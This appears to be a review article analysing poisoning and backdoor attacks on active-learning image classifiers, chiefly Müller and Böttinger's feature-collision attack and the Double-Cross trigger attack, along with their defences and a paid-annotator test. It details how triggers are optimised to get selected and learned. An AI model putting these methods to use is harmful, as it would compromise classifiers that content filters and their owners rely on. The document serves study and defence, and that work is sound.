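The paper's headline selection rate of 94.8% is the mean of the six rates in the table. Müller and Böttinger report this rate even when genuine items outnumber planted ones by 50 to 1. That ratio also looks like an average, because the chance rates imply ratios of roughly 8 to 1 for STL-10, 60 to 1 for audio and nearly 80 to 1 for CIFAR-10.

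The other headline result, a loss of more than 50 percentage points of accuracy, comes from STL-10 with a one-layer head. The remaining five losses range from about 9 to 17 points. Some of those models had low accuracy even without an attack. The audio models reached only about 25%, and guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%, so they lost over 70% of their advantage over guessing.

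The CIFAR-10 models were also weak. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 93% accuracy on the same dataset with a frozen ResNet-50 and a one-layer head, although with enlarged images and 50,000 labels.

### Wasted labels and a damaged model

An attacker may succeed just by wasting the labelling budget, even if the planted items do not damage the model. According to a project description from the Technical University of Munich, an attack on active learning often counts as successful if the model merely fails to improve.

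Müller and Böttinger attribute the loss of accuracy to the contradictory labels, which no head can fit. But a one-layer head under attack also had only 20 genuine labels to learn from, and would probably have done badly even if the planted items had not affected it. The paper does not give the accuracy after the first 20 labels, so readers cannot tell how much of the loss came from each cause.

The results suggest that much of the loss comes from labels wasted on planted items. The two-layer heads did better on photographs, where the learner selected fewer planted items and ended up with 90 or 104 genuine labels. On audio, the learner ended up with 21 genuine labels, and the second layer gave no protection.

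The mathematics of a one-layer head supports the same conclusion. During training, an item with features ζ, predicted probabilities p and correct label y (written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others) changes the weights in proportion to (p − y)ζᵀ. If every feature is zero, the item cannot change the weights. It can change the biases, but equal numbers of such items from each class push the biases towards equality, which is harmless when the classes are equally common. Planted items whose features were all exactly zero would therefore do little direct damage to such a head, though they could do some indirectly, for example by causing training to stop too soon. The features of the actual planted items did not quite reach zero. On STL-10, the attacker's calculation reduced the quantity it was minimising from about 66,000 to 108, and the remainder may have done some harm.

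Lu and colleagues attacked a head on a frozen network without active selection. They added correctly labelled planted images equal to 3% of a 50,000-image training set. Accuracy fell by 21 to 33 points, but only by about 7 once they removed planted images with abnormally large pixel values. In the 2021 tests with one-layer heads, by comparison, 500 of the 520 training examples were planted because the learner selected them. Without selection, the attacker would have had to supply nearly the whole training set to reach that share.

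### Training the extractor as well

Müller and Böttinger report that unfreezing the extractor and training it together with the head completely removed the effect of the attack, though they give no figures.

Experiments by Shafahi and colleagues help explain why. With a frozen network, the head could fit the planted image only by turning its boundary, by 23 degrees on average, which put the chosen test picture on the wrong side. When the researchers trained every layer, the boundary barely moved. The early layers changed instead, returning the planted image's features to those of its own class, so a single planted image no longer worked.

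Unfreezing the extractor may also make the wasted labels useful, because the planted items are real photographs and recordings with correct labels, and a model can learn from them once their features differ. Keeping the labels and switching to another extractor might have the same benefit, but Müller and Böttinger did not try this.

They do not consider unfreezing the extractor a satisfactory defence, because the owner froze it for good reasons. Training 25 million weights on a few hundred items risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. It also takes much more computation than training the head. The owner has to wait for enough labels before unfreezing, and in the meantime the learner can keep spending the budget on planted items.

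A different attack can work even when all the network's layers are trained. Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the chosen test picture into 50 planted images, so that the network could not easily separate them from it. The model then misclassified that picture about 60% of the time. The attack targeted only one picture, so this result is not evidence that an attack on overall accuracy would also work when all the layers are trained.

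### Removing near-duplicates

The planted items are hard for people to spot, but they should be easy to find in the extractor's output. When Müller and Böttinger plotted the features in two dimensions, the genuine items were widely scattered and the planted ones appeared as a single dot. An owner could compare feature vectors before selection and keep one item from each tight cluster. Of 500 planted items with identical features, only one would remain, so there would be no conflicting labels among them. The owner might also lose some genuine near-duplicates, such as successive frames of a video, but those add little to the training data.

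Müller and Böttinger did not test such a filter, and an attacker who expected one could spread the planted items out. The items would then confuse the model less, because a one-layer head with 2,048 features can in principle fit 500 distinct points with any labels, as long as no point is a weighted sum of the others. Points that are only slightly apart would still be hard to fit with the brief, restrained training that suits small data sets. The filter would therefore probably stop the published attack and weaken a modified one.

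Han and colleagues tested other filters on feature-collision images. Their method, SAGE, compares each training image with a few that an expert has already confirmed as clean or planted. With 20 clean examples and two planted ones, it found on average 490 to 497 of 500 planted images in CIFAR-10, but it also filtered out about 270 to 500 genuine ones. An older method, Deep k-NN, flags images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, and it found only 34 to 115 of the planted images.

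SAGE does not need the labels of the images it checks, so an owner could run it on a pool before paying annotators. But someone must first identify two planted items. The images in this test also imitated a single target and all had the same label, unlike those in the 2021 attack.

### Newer pretrained networks

Learners with the same structure are still in use. *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (2024) recommends a linear head on frozen features from DINOv2, a large image network, as an alternative to retraining the whole network when labels are scarce. The method in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) calculates DINOv2 features once and reuses them in every round. Searching the stored features for near-duplicates takes little compute, but unfreezing the network would mean recalculating them.

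No published study appears to have repeated the 2021 attack on an active learner with a network of this kind. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same objective on other pretrained networks to give many images the features of one chosen picture. On average across ten networks, 61% to 100% of the altered images received that picture's class, depending on the data. Those networks were small, and the attack took place after training.

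*Poison once, fool many*, by Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, attacked image search based on the larger public models CLIP and BLIP-2. They altered a picture so that its features matched a written query and rewordings of it. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files or using networks trained to resist such changes greatly reduced the effect. An active learner's owner could also compress incoming images without retraining the extractor.

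An attacker would probably also have to replace the vector of zeros. DINOv2, like most networks of its type, normally ends with a step that gives all feature vectors roughly the same length, so no image can have features near zero. The attacker could target a different vector, but a one-layer head's weights would then affect the predictions for that vector, and the attacker could no longer count on high uncertainty at the first query.

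## The Double-Cross attack: a trigger built to be selected (2021)

Müller and Böttinger's attack makes a model less accurate on everything, which its owner will probably notice. In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) instead used planted items to create a backdoor, so the model fails only when the attacker wants it to. Their example is a filter for racist and other unacceptable pictures in online adverts. Advertisers keep uploading new pictures, and the filter sends the ones it is unsure about to human annotators and retrains on their labels.

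The attacker uploads harmless adverts with a faint pattern spread over each picture. The pattern makes the filter unsure, so the adverts go to the annotators, who see nothing wrong and mark them "acceptable". During retraining, the filter learns to treat the pattern as a sign of an acceptable advert. When the attacker later puts the same pattern on a racist advert, the filter lets it through. One pattern works on any picture, so the attacker only has to prepare it once.

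### Honest annotators and correct labels

The attack is named for manipulating both the learning algorithm and the annotators. The annotators label honestly and correctly, although the abstract describes misleading them "into assigning an adversary-selected label". A harmless advert with a faint pattern on it is still harmless, so "acceptable" is the correct label. The attacker deceives the annotators only by hiding the trigger from them.

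This makes Double-Cross a clean-label attack. It depends on competent annotators, because every wrong label would weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, which the attacker chooses. Paid annotators on Amazon's SageMaker platform gave nearly all of the researchers' images the intended label.

Correct labels also limit what the attacker can achieve, since the attack needs genuine pictures of the target class. These are easy to find when the target class is "acceptable". Someone who wanted the filter to block a competitor's harmless adverts would have to upload offensive pictures with the trigger on them, and the platform might close the account before the attack worked.

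### What the attacker knows and what the learner selects

The attacker is an outsider who does not know the model's architecture or parameters. The attacker can submit pictures to the model, see its responses, and offer unlabelled pictures for the next round of training. The attacker also knows the acquisition function in the grey-box version, but not in the black-box version, where only predicted labels are visible.

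The learner works in the stream setting and selects by margin, the difference between its two highest class probabilities for a picture. It sends a picture to the annotators if the margin is below 0.3 and drops it otherwise. For example, a picture with top probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30 has a margin of 0.25, so it goes to the annotators.

The learner retrains only at the end of a round, so the model scores a whole round of planted pictures before it learns anything from them. This helps the attacker because the planted pictures all receive the same label, and the model would otherwise soon stop being uncertain about them.

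### Why an ordinary patch may never reach an annotator

Many earlier backdoor attacks used a small patch, such as a black square in the corner of each training picture. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the model will probably still classify a picture of a cat with such a square as a cat, with high confidence. An active learner would then not select the picture for labelling, so the attack would fail however many of these pictures were planted.

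The pattern therefore has to make the model uncertain without affecting how people judge the picture. In the advert example, the filter must be uncertain about a picture that any annotator would approve.

A confident model would probably also learn less from the patch if such pictures did get into training. In standard classifier training, each example pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that class. If the trigger lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, 1 − p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and the push becomes 50 times as large. A trigger that lowers the model's confidence therefore gives training more to correct, and the trigger is the only thing all the planted pictures share.

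Random noise can also make a model less certain. In a black-box test with Rottweilers as the target class, a simple noise trigger about as faint as the learned one reached a success rate of about 60%. The learned trigger therefore improves on a crude method that already works fairly well. In the grey-box setting, the learned trigger was both more successful than noise and clearly harder to see. The researchers also think they could adapt a patch by using the model's uncertainty to choose where in the picture to put it.

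### How the generator learns a trigger

The attacker produces the pattern with a generator, a second neural network that turns random numbers into small pixel changes. The generator does not receive the picture that will carry the pattern as input, so the pattern cannot depend on that picture's content. The attacker adds the pattern pixel by pixel to genuine pictures of the target class, submits the results to the victim model, and uses the responses to improve the generator.

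Two losses, or penalties, guide this training. The first limits the trigger's visibility by penalising any trigger whose L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, falls outside a chosen range. For ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, the range was 20 ± 10. The upper limit keeps the trigger faint, and the lower limit stops the generator from satisfying this loss by producing no trigger at all.

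The second loss concerns selectability, or how likely the learner is to select the picture. The attacker calculates it only for triggers whose strength is within the range. If t is a trigger, x a picture, M(t) the visibility penalty and n the number of pictures in the batch with an acceptable trigger, the grey-box attacker minimises

Σ M(t) + (100 / n) Σ margin(x + t).

Suppose the triggers for two pictures in a batch of ten are too strong. The attacker adds up the penalties for those two pictures and does not submit them to the model. If the other eight have an average margin of 0.20, they add 20 to the total. Lowering their average margin to 0.05 would reduce their contribution to 5.

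The formula sums the visibility penalties but averages the margins, so one conspicuous trigger counts for more than one picture the learner would ignore. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues chose this because an attacker can make up for unselected pictures by submitting more pictures, while a single conspicuous trigger might alarm an annotator.

A black-box attacker cannot calculate margins, so it uses wrong predictions as a stand-in:

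Σ M(t) + (10 / n) Σ [the model predicts the target class].

The expression in brackets is 1 if the model still classifies the picture correctly and 0 if not. The current model makes these mistakes before the annotators give the correct label. The researchers reason that a model is probably not very sure about a picture it has just misclassified.

The stand-in can be wrong in both directions. A picture given a probability of 0.48 for the correct class and 0.46 for another counts as a failure, although the learner would select it. A picture given a probability of 0.95 for a wrong class counts as a success, but the learner would not select it because its margin is at least 0.90.

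Neither loss rewards triggers that the model will learn easily during retraining. To optimise for that directly, the attacker would have to simulate retraining a model it cannot see. Instead, the attacker relies on putting the same trigger on every planted picture, which gives the model a regular pattern that always accompanies one label.

### A stronger trigger at test time

A picture submitted after retraining does not have to pass the acquisition function or the annotators, so the attacker can make the trigger more visible by multiplying all its pixel changes by a constant. This raised the success rate without affecting selection or labelling. In one set of ImageNet tests, the trigger was up to three times as strong in the pictures submitted after retraining as in the planted ones.

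For the smaller pictures in CIFAR-10 and SVHN (street photographs of house numbers), the researchers used a factor of 1.5, chosen so that the trigger's L2 norm averaged less than 16% of the clean picture's. Each success rate in this study therefore applies to a particular pair of trigger strengths, one in training and one in use. An attacker who had to keep the trigger as faint in use as in training would usually do worse.

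The trigger's design also helps rule out another explanation for a high success rate, that the trigger is strong enough to fool a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker designed it to make pictures of the target class look less like that class, so it should push the original model's predictions away from the target. If the retrained model assigns the target class to other pictures carrying the trigger, it most likely learned to do so from the planted ones.

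### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used ResNet-50, an image network, and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes as targets. After retraining, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of test pictures containing the trigger and lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures. Planted pictures made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

In one grey-box setting with Rottweilers as the target class, the model trained on 778 planted pictures out of about 1.2 million, or 0.06%. That share understates the attack's size because most of the 1.2 million pictures show other classes. An average ImageNet class has only about 1,280 pictures, so the planted pictures equalled about 60% of an average class.

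It also matters whether the planted pictures were added to the genuine ones or replaced them. Mendez (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, writes that they replaced them. By that account, the researchers put the trigger on all pictures of the target class, tested which ones the learner would select, and removed the clean original of each planted picture. More than half of the Rottweilers in that round would then have carried the trigger. An outsider can add pictures but can't remove the owner's, though even with the originals left in place, planted pictures would have made up nearly 40% of the class.

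Using fewer planted pictures lowered the success rate. The rate was clearly lower with a limit of 256 pictures than with no limit, and the researchers called it "reasonably high" with 512. Two rounds with 256 pictures each worked better than one round with 512, so an attacker who can wait needs fewer pictures at a time, which also makes the attack harder to notice.

More rounds can also make up for a fainter trigger. With toy terriers as the target class, the researchers used a fainter trigger in training, continued for up to 14 rounds, and reached high success rates.

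In these tests, the learner discarded each planted picture after training on it once. Many real learners keep labelled items and train on them again every round, which should strengthen the association, so in this respect the tests probably understate the danger.

### Smaller pictures and many rounds

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report results only for the stricter black-box version, run over 50 rounds. They targeted each class in turn. The attack succeeded on average in 67.7% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% on SVHN. The table gives the averages and the results for six individual classes, with planted pictures counted per round.

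| Collection | Target class | Planted pictures | All pictures of the class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of all ten | 28 | 5,000 | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Aeroplane | 35 | 5,000 | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deer | 19 | 5,000 | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truck | 10 | 5,000 | 70.7% |
| SVHN | Average of all ten | 283 | 7,326 | 48.1% |
| SVHN | Digit 1 | 345 | 13,861 | 67.2% |
| SVHN | Digit 2 | 272 | 10,585 | 53.3% |
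| SVHN | Digit 5 | 288 | 6,882 | 54.4% |

These figures are better evidence than the ImageNet ones that an attack can work with a small share of planted pictures. On CIFAR-10, only about 0.6% of the target class carried the trigger in an average round. But the attacker had to keep this up for 50 rounds, so the model trained on planted pictures about 1,400 times.

The number of planted pictures does not explain the differences in success. The truck attack used about half as many as the deer attack and did slightly better, and the SVHN attacks used about ten times as many as the CIFAR-10 attacks and did worse. The researchers found it harder to generate effective noise for small, low-resolution pictures. They also tuned the settings on a single CIFAR-10 class, cats, and applied them unchanged to the other classes and to SVHN, so separate tuning might have given higher figures. However, the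 figures for individual classes come from the pair of trigger strengths that worked best for each class, which an attacker could identify only by trying different pairs.

If Mendez is right that the researchers offered the learner every picture of the class, the table implies that it selected only 28 of 5,000 planted pictures (0.6%) in an average CIFAR-10 round, about 4% on SVHN and roughly 60% in the Rottweiler test. The CIFAR-10 model was 95% accurate and had probably trained on the clean versions of these pictures, so it may have been unusually confident about them. An attacker uploading new pictures might do better. Otherwise, to get 28 pictures labelled, the attacker would have to upload thousands of ordinary-looking pictures that achieved nothing.

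Network size had no consistent effect on the attack's success rate, which was 82%, 73%, 64% and 78% against ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a new generator for each network, so these figures do not show whether a trigger made for one model works on another.

### Up to 520,000 queries

The attacker has to query the victim model while training the generator. On ImageNet, this took up to about 520,000 queries, or 1,300 pictures in each of 400 training passes. The actual total was lower because the attacker did not submit pictures whose triggers broke the visibility limits, which was common early in training.

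Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also tried stopping earlier. The victim could still learn the resulting triggers, but people could see them more easily. Some runs produced a faint trigger with few queries, but this depended heavily on the generator's random starting values. An attacker could perhaps start several generators and continue only with the most promising, though each extra generator would add queries.

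The victim may notice half a million queries, even though each one looks like an ordinary request. At one per second, they would take six days. On an advertising platform, a query might mean uploading an advert and waiting for a decision, and few advertisers upload hundreds of thousands of versions of the same pictures. Such a platform would also normally return only "accepted" or "rejected", so the attacker would have to use the black-box version. A service that sells predictions through a programming interface is a more plausible victim, because it normally receives large numbers of automated requests.

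The queries could interfere with the attack if the learner treats every incoming picture as a candidate for labelling. The trial pictures are designed to make the model uncertain, so many would go to annotators before the trigger was finished. The model would then train on a mixture of patterns, and the sudden demand for labels might attract attention. The 2021 study avoids this by separating queries to the model from pictures offered for training.

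### Trojan, evasion and ordinary clean-label attacks

Double-Cross combines elements of several older attacks. In a trojan attack, as the researchers use the term, the attacker supplies a finished model that already contains a backdoor. Because the attacker controls all of the training, the trigger can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, and nobody else has to label anything. An evasion attack leaves training alone and makes a small change to an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. The attacker usually has to calculate a new change for each input.

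| Attack | Influence on training | Must the learner select the items? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | Complete | No | The same for all inputs, at any strength |
| Evasion | None | No | Faint, calculated for each input |
| Ordinary clean-label backdoor | Adds correctly labelled items | No | The same for all inputs, inconspicuous in training |
| Double-Cross | Offers unlabelled items | Yes | The same for all inputs, faint in training |

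The Double-Cross attack most closely resembles ordinary clean-label backdoors. Designers of those backdoors typically assume that every planted item enters the training set before training begins, so the model sees each item many times. The victim model doesn't exist yet, so the attacker can't query it and designs the trigger on a substitute model. A Double-Cross attacker targets a model that already works well and selects its own new training items. The attacker has to get its items selected and change what the model has learned, but can test the trigger on that model.

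Owners can also keep a backdoor without knowing it. An evasion attack may stop working when the owner retrains the model, because the attacker calculated the change to the input for the old version. In the Double-Cross tests, however, retraining on more planted pictures strengthened the backdoor. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues did not report how long the backdoor would last if the attacker stopped supplying pictures and the owner kept training on clean ones.

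### Training the model to ignore small changes

The trigger is a small, almost invisible change, so an obvious defence is to make the model insensitive to such changes. Adversarially robust training does this by searching for the small change to each training picture that would mislead the model most, then training on the altered picture with its correct label. A model trained this way should rely more on the shapes of objects and less on faint noise.

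Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10. They started with a robust model published by others, trained to resist changes up to a strength of 0.5, and continued the robust training in every round of the attack. With a trigger scale of 0.75, the success rate was 15.5% after 50 rounds. With a scale of 1, it was 23.2% after 20 rounds, and the researchers thought more computing time might add one to ten percentage points. The triggers were somewhat visible, but the objects in the pictures were still easy to recognise.

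These figures are far below the average of 67.7% without the defence, but well above what ordinary errors would produce. The robust model misclassified about 10% of clean pictures. If it spread these errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 1% of the pictures from other classes would end up in the target class. The defence greatly weakened the attack but did not stop it. A success rate of one in five may be enough for an attacker who can submit the same racist advert with small variations.

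The test was brief, and its two runs differ in both trigger strength and number of rounds, so they don't show how much a stronger trigger helps by itself. The researchers also tried only one level of robustness. At a robustness level of 1.0, the model might have resisted better, but its accuracy on clean pictures would have been 81%, compared with 90% at 0.5 and 95% without robust training. They did not test the defence on ImageNet because the published robust ImageNet models had lost at least 20% of their accuracy.

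Other studies of robust training and backdoors reach different conclusions, and none of them involve active selection. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that robust training can make backdoor attacks much more successful. They put a small patch on correctly labelled pictures making up 5% of the training set. Robust training raised the attack's success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Even a single-pixel patch succeeded about 70% of the time on the robust CIFAR-10 model, compared with 31% on the ordinary one.

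Weng and colleagues explain this by noting that a robust model learns to ignore fragile patterns and rely on ones that survive small changes. A distinct patch that always appears with one class is a very reliable pattern. An owner who uses robust training to defend against Double-Cross could therefore make the model more vulnerable to a patch attack, as long as the attacker can get the learner to select the patched items.

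In contrast, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that a backdoor succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time after robust training, although it worked very reliably on a model with ordinary training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile such results in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They found that protection depends on how the pictures are changed during robust training. Spatial changes gave notable protection against patches, and a mixture of methods gave satisfactory protection against several kinds of trigger.

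By this reasoning, the usual robust training should work better against Double-Cross's faint noise than against a patch, which fits the drop from 67.7%. But it can also fail against noise triggers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Robust training made three networks much more resistant to ordinary evasion attacks on CIFAR-10 without reducing Grond's success rate. At most, an owner can expect robust training to make some triggers less effective while lowering accuracy.

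The other obvious defence is to screen out unusual pictures before training, but this conflicts with the purpose of active learning, which is to find pictures unlike those the model already handles well. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also considered teaching annotators to spot the trigger, which is visible when they zoom in on a planted picture. However, it is hard to describe what annotators should look for, because an attacker can generate a different pattern.

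### Later experiments

The research group released its code (FPSG-UIUC's *Double Cross*), which includes the noise baseline, the robust victim model and an option to vary the number of queries. No one appears to have independently replicated the attack. Zhi and colleagues described their 2025 attack as the first to exploit the acquisition function for poisoning, although Double-Cross had done so four years earlier.

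Mendez's thesis is the closest to a follow-up, but it changes most of the design. Mendez considered 520,000 queries too many and instead used two existing kinds of trigger: LIRA, which adds learned noise, and WaNet, which slightly warps the picture. The learner chose pictures from a pool by least confidence. In most of the experiments, the attacker added the trigger only to pictures that the learner had already selected, so the trigger didn't have to get them selected, which is the problem Double-Cross was built to solve. Adding the trigger at that stage also requires access to the labelling process that an outsider doesn't have.

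With 1% of the data poisoned, some of these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on MNIST's handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and larger networks were more resistant. The result most relevant to Double-Cross is that adding the trigger after selection consistently worked better than adding it before, even when the attacker poisoned few pictures. Selection is therefore an obstacle for triggers not designed to be selected.

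Mendez also found that clean-label attacks depended heavily on how many planted pictures reached each round. An attacker restricted to correct labels can use only the selected pictures that belong to the target class, and there were sometimes few. A Double-Cross attacker is less limited because it supplies its own pictures of that class.

Most work on defending active learners has addressed a different problem. In *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024) studied learners that face a changing series of evasion attacks. Their method penalises large changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data, so that the model does not forget what it has learned. They measured the model's accuracy on perturbed pictures but did not test for backdoors. The penalty might make the model slower to learn a trigger, but it would also make it slower to learn anything else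 new, and it might preserve a backdoor the model had already learned.

### Other learners and other kinds of data

All the laboratory results come from a learner that selects by margin with a fixed threshold. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues acknowledge that a grey-box attacker who prepares for the wrong acquisition function might do worse. The black-box version does not use the acquisition function, but they tested it only against margin selection. It should also work to some extent against entropy and least confidence, since both favour uncertain pictures too.

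A pool with a small labeling budget would be harder for the attacker than the stream in these tests. If the learner labels only the most uncertain 1% of a large pool, it could easily pass over a planted picture with a margin of 0.25 in favor of genuine pictures with margins close to zero. The attacker would have to lower the margin, which would probably require a more visible trigger or more queries.

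The victims were image classifiers with all layers trained. A learner with a frozen feature extractor and a small head, like those in Müller and Böttinger's tests, could learn the trigger only if the pattern left a recognisable trace in the extracted features. An attacker cannot add faint noise to a sentence, so any trigger in text would have to consist of words or characters that the annotators might read.

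## The Double-Cross test with paid annotators on Amazon SageMaker

David Miller's group and Müller and Böttinger used a program to label their planted items, so they had to assume that people would have given suitable labels. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested that assumption for Double-Cross. In June 2020 they sent images containing their triggers to paid workers through SageMaker Ground Truth, an Amazon labelling service. The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

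The researchers attacked only their own ResNet-50, which they had set up in SageMaker, so the test could not harm other customers. Their local ethics board approved the study. The images came from ImageNet and posed no known risk to the workers.

### A looser threshold than in the laboratory

The researchers started from a SageMaker template for customers who bring their own model, and kept the default settings where they could. By default, the service sent an image to the workers if its margin was below 0.5, compared with 0.3 in the laboratory runs. SageMaker would therefore also send images with margins between 0.3 and 0.5, which the laboratory learner would have dropped.

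All the triggered images passed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers reused images from their laboratory runs against the same type of model. An image with a margin below 0.3 is bound to pass a threshold of 0.5 on the same model. The test therefore does not provide a new estimate of how often images uploaded by an attacker would be selected.

The SageMaker test showed that the service's default threshold was easier to pass than the laboratory one. In a separate test with Rottweilers, raising the threshold let more triggered images through, so the laboratory runs may understate how many triggered images an attacker could get labelled on such a service.

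### A thousand images and three thousand answers

The researchers prepared two sets of 500 images, one for the grey-box attack and one for the black-box attack. The sets used the same photographs and differed only in their triggers. Each set had 100 images from each of five classes. The three target classes were recreational vehicles (RVs), Rottweilers and crayfish, and each had 35 images with a trigger and 65 clean images. The other two classes, hummingbirds and great grey owls, had only clean images, so each set contained 105 triggered and 395 clean images.

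Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five class names or "unsure". Three workers labelled each image, and all 3,000 answers arrived in under an hour.

Workers gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted, which was also the correct one. They labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly. The table shows the published percentages for the target classes converted into numbers of images.

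| Trigger | Class | Triggered images correct | Triggered images "unsure" | Clean images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | RV | 35 of 35 | 0 | 65 of 65 |
| Grey-box | Rottweiler | 35 of 35 | 0 | 64 of 65 |
| Grey-box | Crayfish | 34 of 35 | 1 | 65 of 65 |
| Black-box | RV | 35 of 35 | 0 | 64 of 65 |
| Black-box | Rottweiler | 35 of 35 | 0 | 64 of 65 |
| Black-box | Crayfish | 32 of 35 | 3 | 65 of 65 |

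The weakest result was for black-box crayfish, with 91.4% correct and 8.6% "unsure". The four failures among triggered images were all crayfish that annotators marked "unsure". Annotators gave wrong labels to two clean images, an RV and a Rottweiler, but to no triggered images.

Four failures among 210 triggered images and about seven among 790 clean ones are too few to show a general difference. The crayfish results are more suggestive. All four "unsure" answers among the 200 crayfish images were for triggered ones, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. The trigger probably made some crayfish harder to recognise. But the triggered and clean images were different photographs, and the same 35 crayfish photographs carried a trigger in both sets, so one or two unclear originals could also explain the result. Showing workers those 35 photographs without a trigger would have shown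 which explanation was correct.

These figures also leave out some disagreement between workers. They are percentages of images, and Ground Truth combines several workers' answers into a single label for each image, according to AWS. If one worker in three found an image strange, the combined label might not show it.

The attacker loses few images to "unsure" labels. At the worst rate in the table, an attacker who needs 512 correctly labelled images must get about 560 selected. The greater risk is that an owner looks through the "unsure" images and finds the same faint pattern on several of them.

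### What the workers had to do

SageMaker's labelling guidelines did not mention tampered images, and the researchers did not warn the workers about them because they wanted a realistic test. A warning might not have changed much. Han and colleagues cite an inspection of a different kind of attack, in which professional annotators missed most of the tampered images even though they were looking for them.

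The test measured which label the workers chose, not whether they noticed the trigger. A worker who sees an odd texture on a picture of a dog will still choose "Rottweiler", since the dog is recognisable and the only other sensible answer is "unsure". The 98.1% is therefore good evidence that a trigger does not prevent correct labelling, but poor evidence that people can't see it. About a fifth of the images in each set carried a trigger, so anyone who labelled many images had plenty of chances to notice, but no obvious way to report a pattern.

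The classes were also very easy to tell apart. Rottweilers were the only dogs among the five, so a worker who recognised a dog could pick the right answer without knowing the breed. The model had to choose among 1,000 classes, including other dog breeds. Workers given the same choice might have made more errors because of noise over a dog's coat.

Easy classes are somewhat realistic, because a Double-Cross attacker chooses which pictures to upload. Someone attacking the advert filter can use pictures that any annotator would approve at a glance. The result is less informative about material such as medical scans, where a faint texture may affect the diagnosis and the attacker has fewer unmistakable examples to choose from.

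### From separate steps to a complete attack

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues write that they carried out the attack "end-to-end". They tested every step, but not in one continuous attack on a live system. They made the triggers and measured the backdoor in the laboratory, then tested selection and labelling on SageMaker. They reasoned that images which passed both SageMaker tests would have the same effect on the model as in the laboratory.

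That reasoning is sound for the labels. If workers had marked 1.9% of the 778 planted Rottweilers in the largest laboratory run "unsure", the attacker would have lost about 15 of them, which would hardly have weakened the backdoor. But an attacker would also have to send a working service hundreds of thousands of queries without being blocked, then get new pictures selected from among everyone else's. The test could not cover either problem, because the researchers controlled the model and decided which images the workers saw.

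The experiment is also small, with three target classes and one source of workers. It can no longer be repeated exactly. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) announces that the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026 and that Ground Truth customers can no longer use its workers. Ground Truth stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Existing customers can still use the service with their own staff or an outside labelling company.

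The workforce had probably changed before then. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI for their tasks. A worker choosing between five buttons has less reason to use AI than one writing text. But a model labeling the images could react to a trigger that a person would overlook, so the 2020 result applies only to people who look at the images themselves.

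### Labels that no person gives

An ordinary learner in the stream setting drops any item about which the model is confident. SageMaker instead gave such items the model's own label and, according to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, used them in the next round of training. They note in a footnote that this could give an attacker a second way to attack, by designing a trigger that makes the model confident of the target label. The planted images would then enter training without a person seeing them. The researchers did not test this attack.

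AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes how the built-in version of the service works today. The service first sends a random sample of the data to human workers and uses their labels to train and validate a model. It then calculates a confidence threshold from the validation results. For image and text classification, automatic labels above this threshold should agree with human labels at least 95% of the time. The model labels the items above the threshold, and people label some of the low-confidence items. The service then updates the model, recalculates the threshold and repeats the process until every item has a label or the budget runs out.

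Automatic labels can make up much of the finished data set. AWS's *Bring your own model for Amazon SageMaker labeling workflows with active learning* gives an example with 10,000 news articles in which the model supplied 48% of the labels.

The current documentation differs from the 2021 account in that only labels from people update the labelling model in the built-in version. The researchers used the version for customers' own models, which may explain the difference. Either way, automatic labels go into the finished data set, and AWS suggests that customers may want to train another model on that data. The second route then leads to that model.

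If the service continues until every item has a label, every planted item gets into the data set, and selection decides only whether a person or the model labels it. An ordinary active learner would probably drop a photograph of a cat with a black square in the corner, but here the model would correctly label it "cat" and keep it. A new model trained on enough such photographs could learn the square as a trigger, as in an ordinary clean-label backdoor.

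The attacker could also try to get items labelled wrongly. Small changes to a photograph of a lorry might make the labelling model confident that it shows a cat. The photograph would then enter the data set labelled as a cat, without any annotator making a mistake or working with the attacker. Double-Cross can't achieve this with honest annotators, because they would label the photograph as a lorry.

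In both cases, the labelling model would learn little from labels it had assigned confidently. A new model starts without that confidence and learns from the labels as given, so it is at greater risk.

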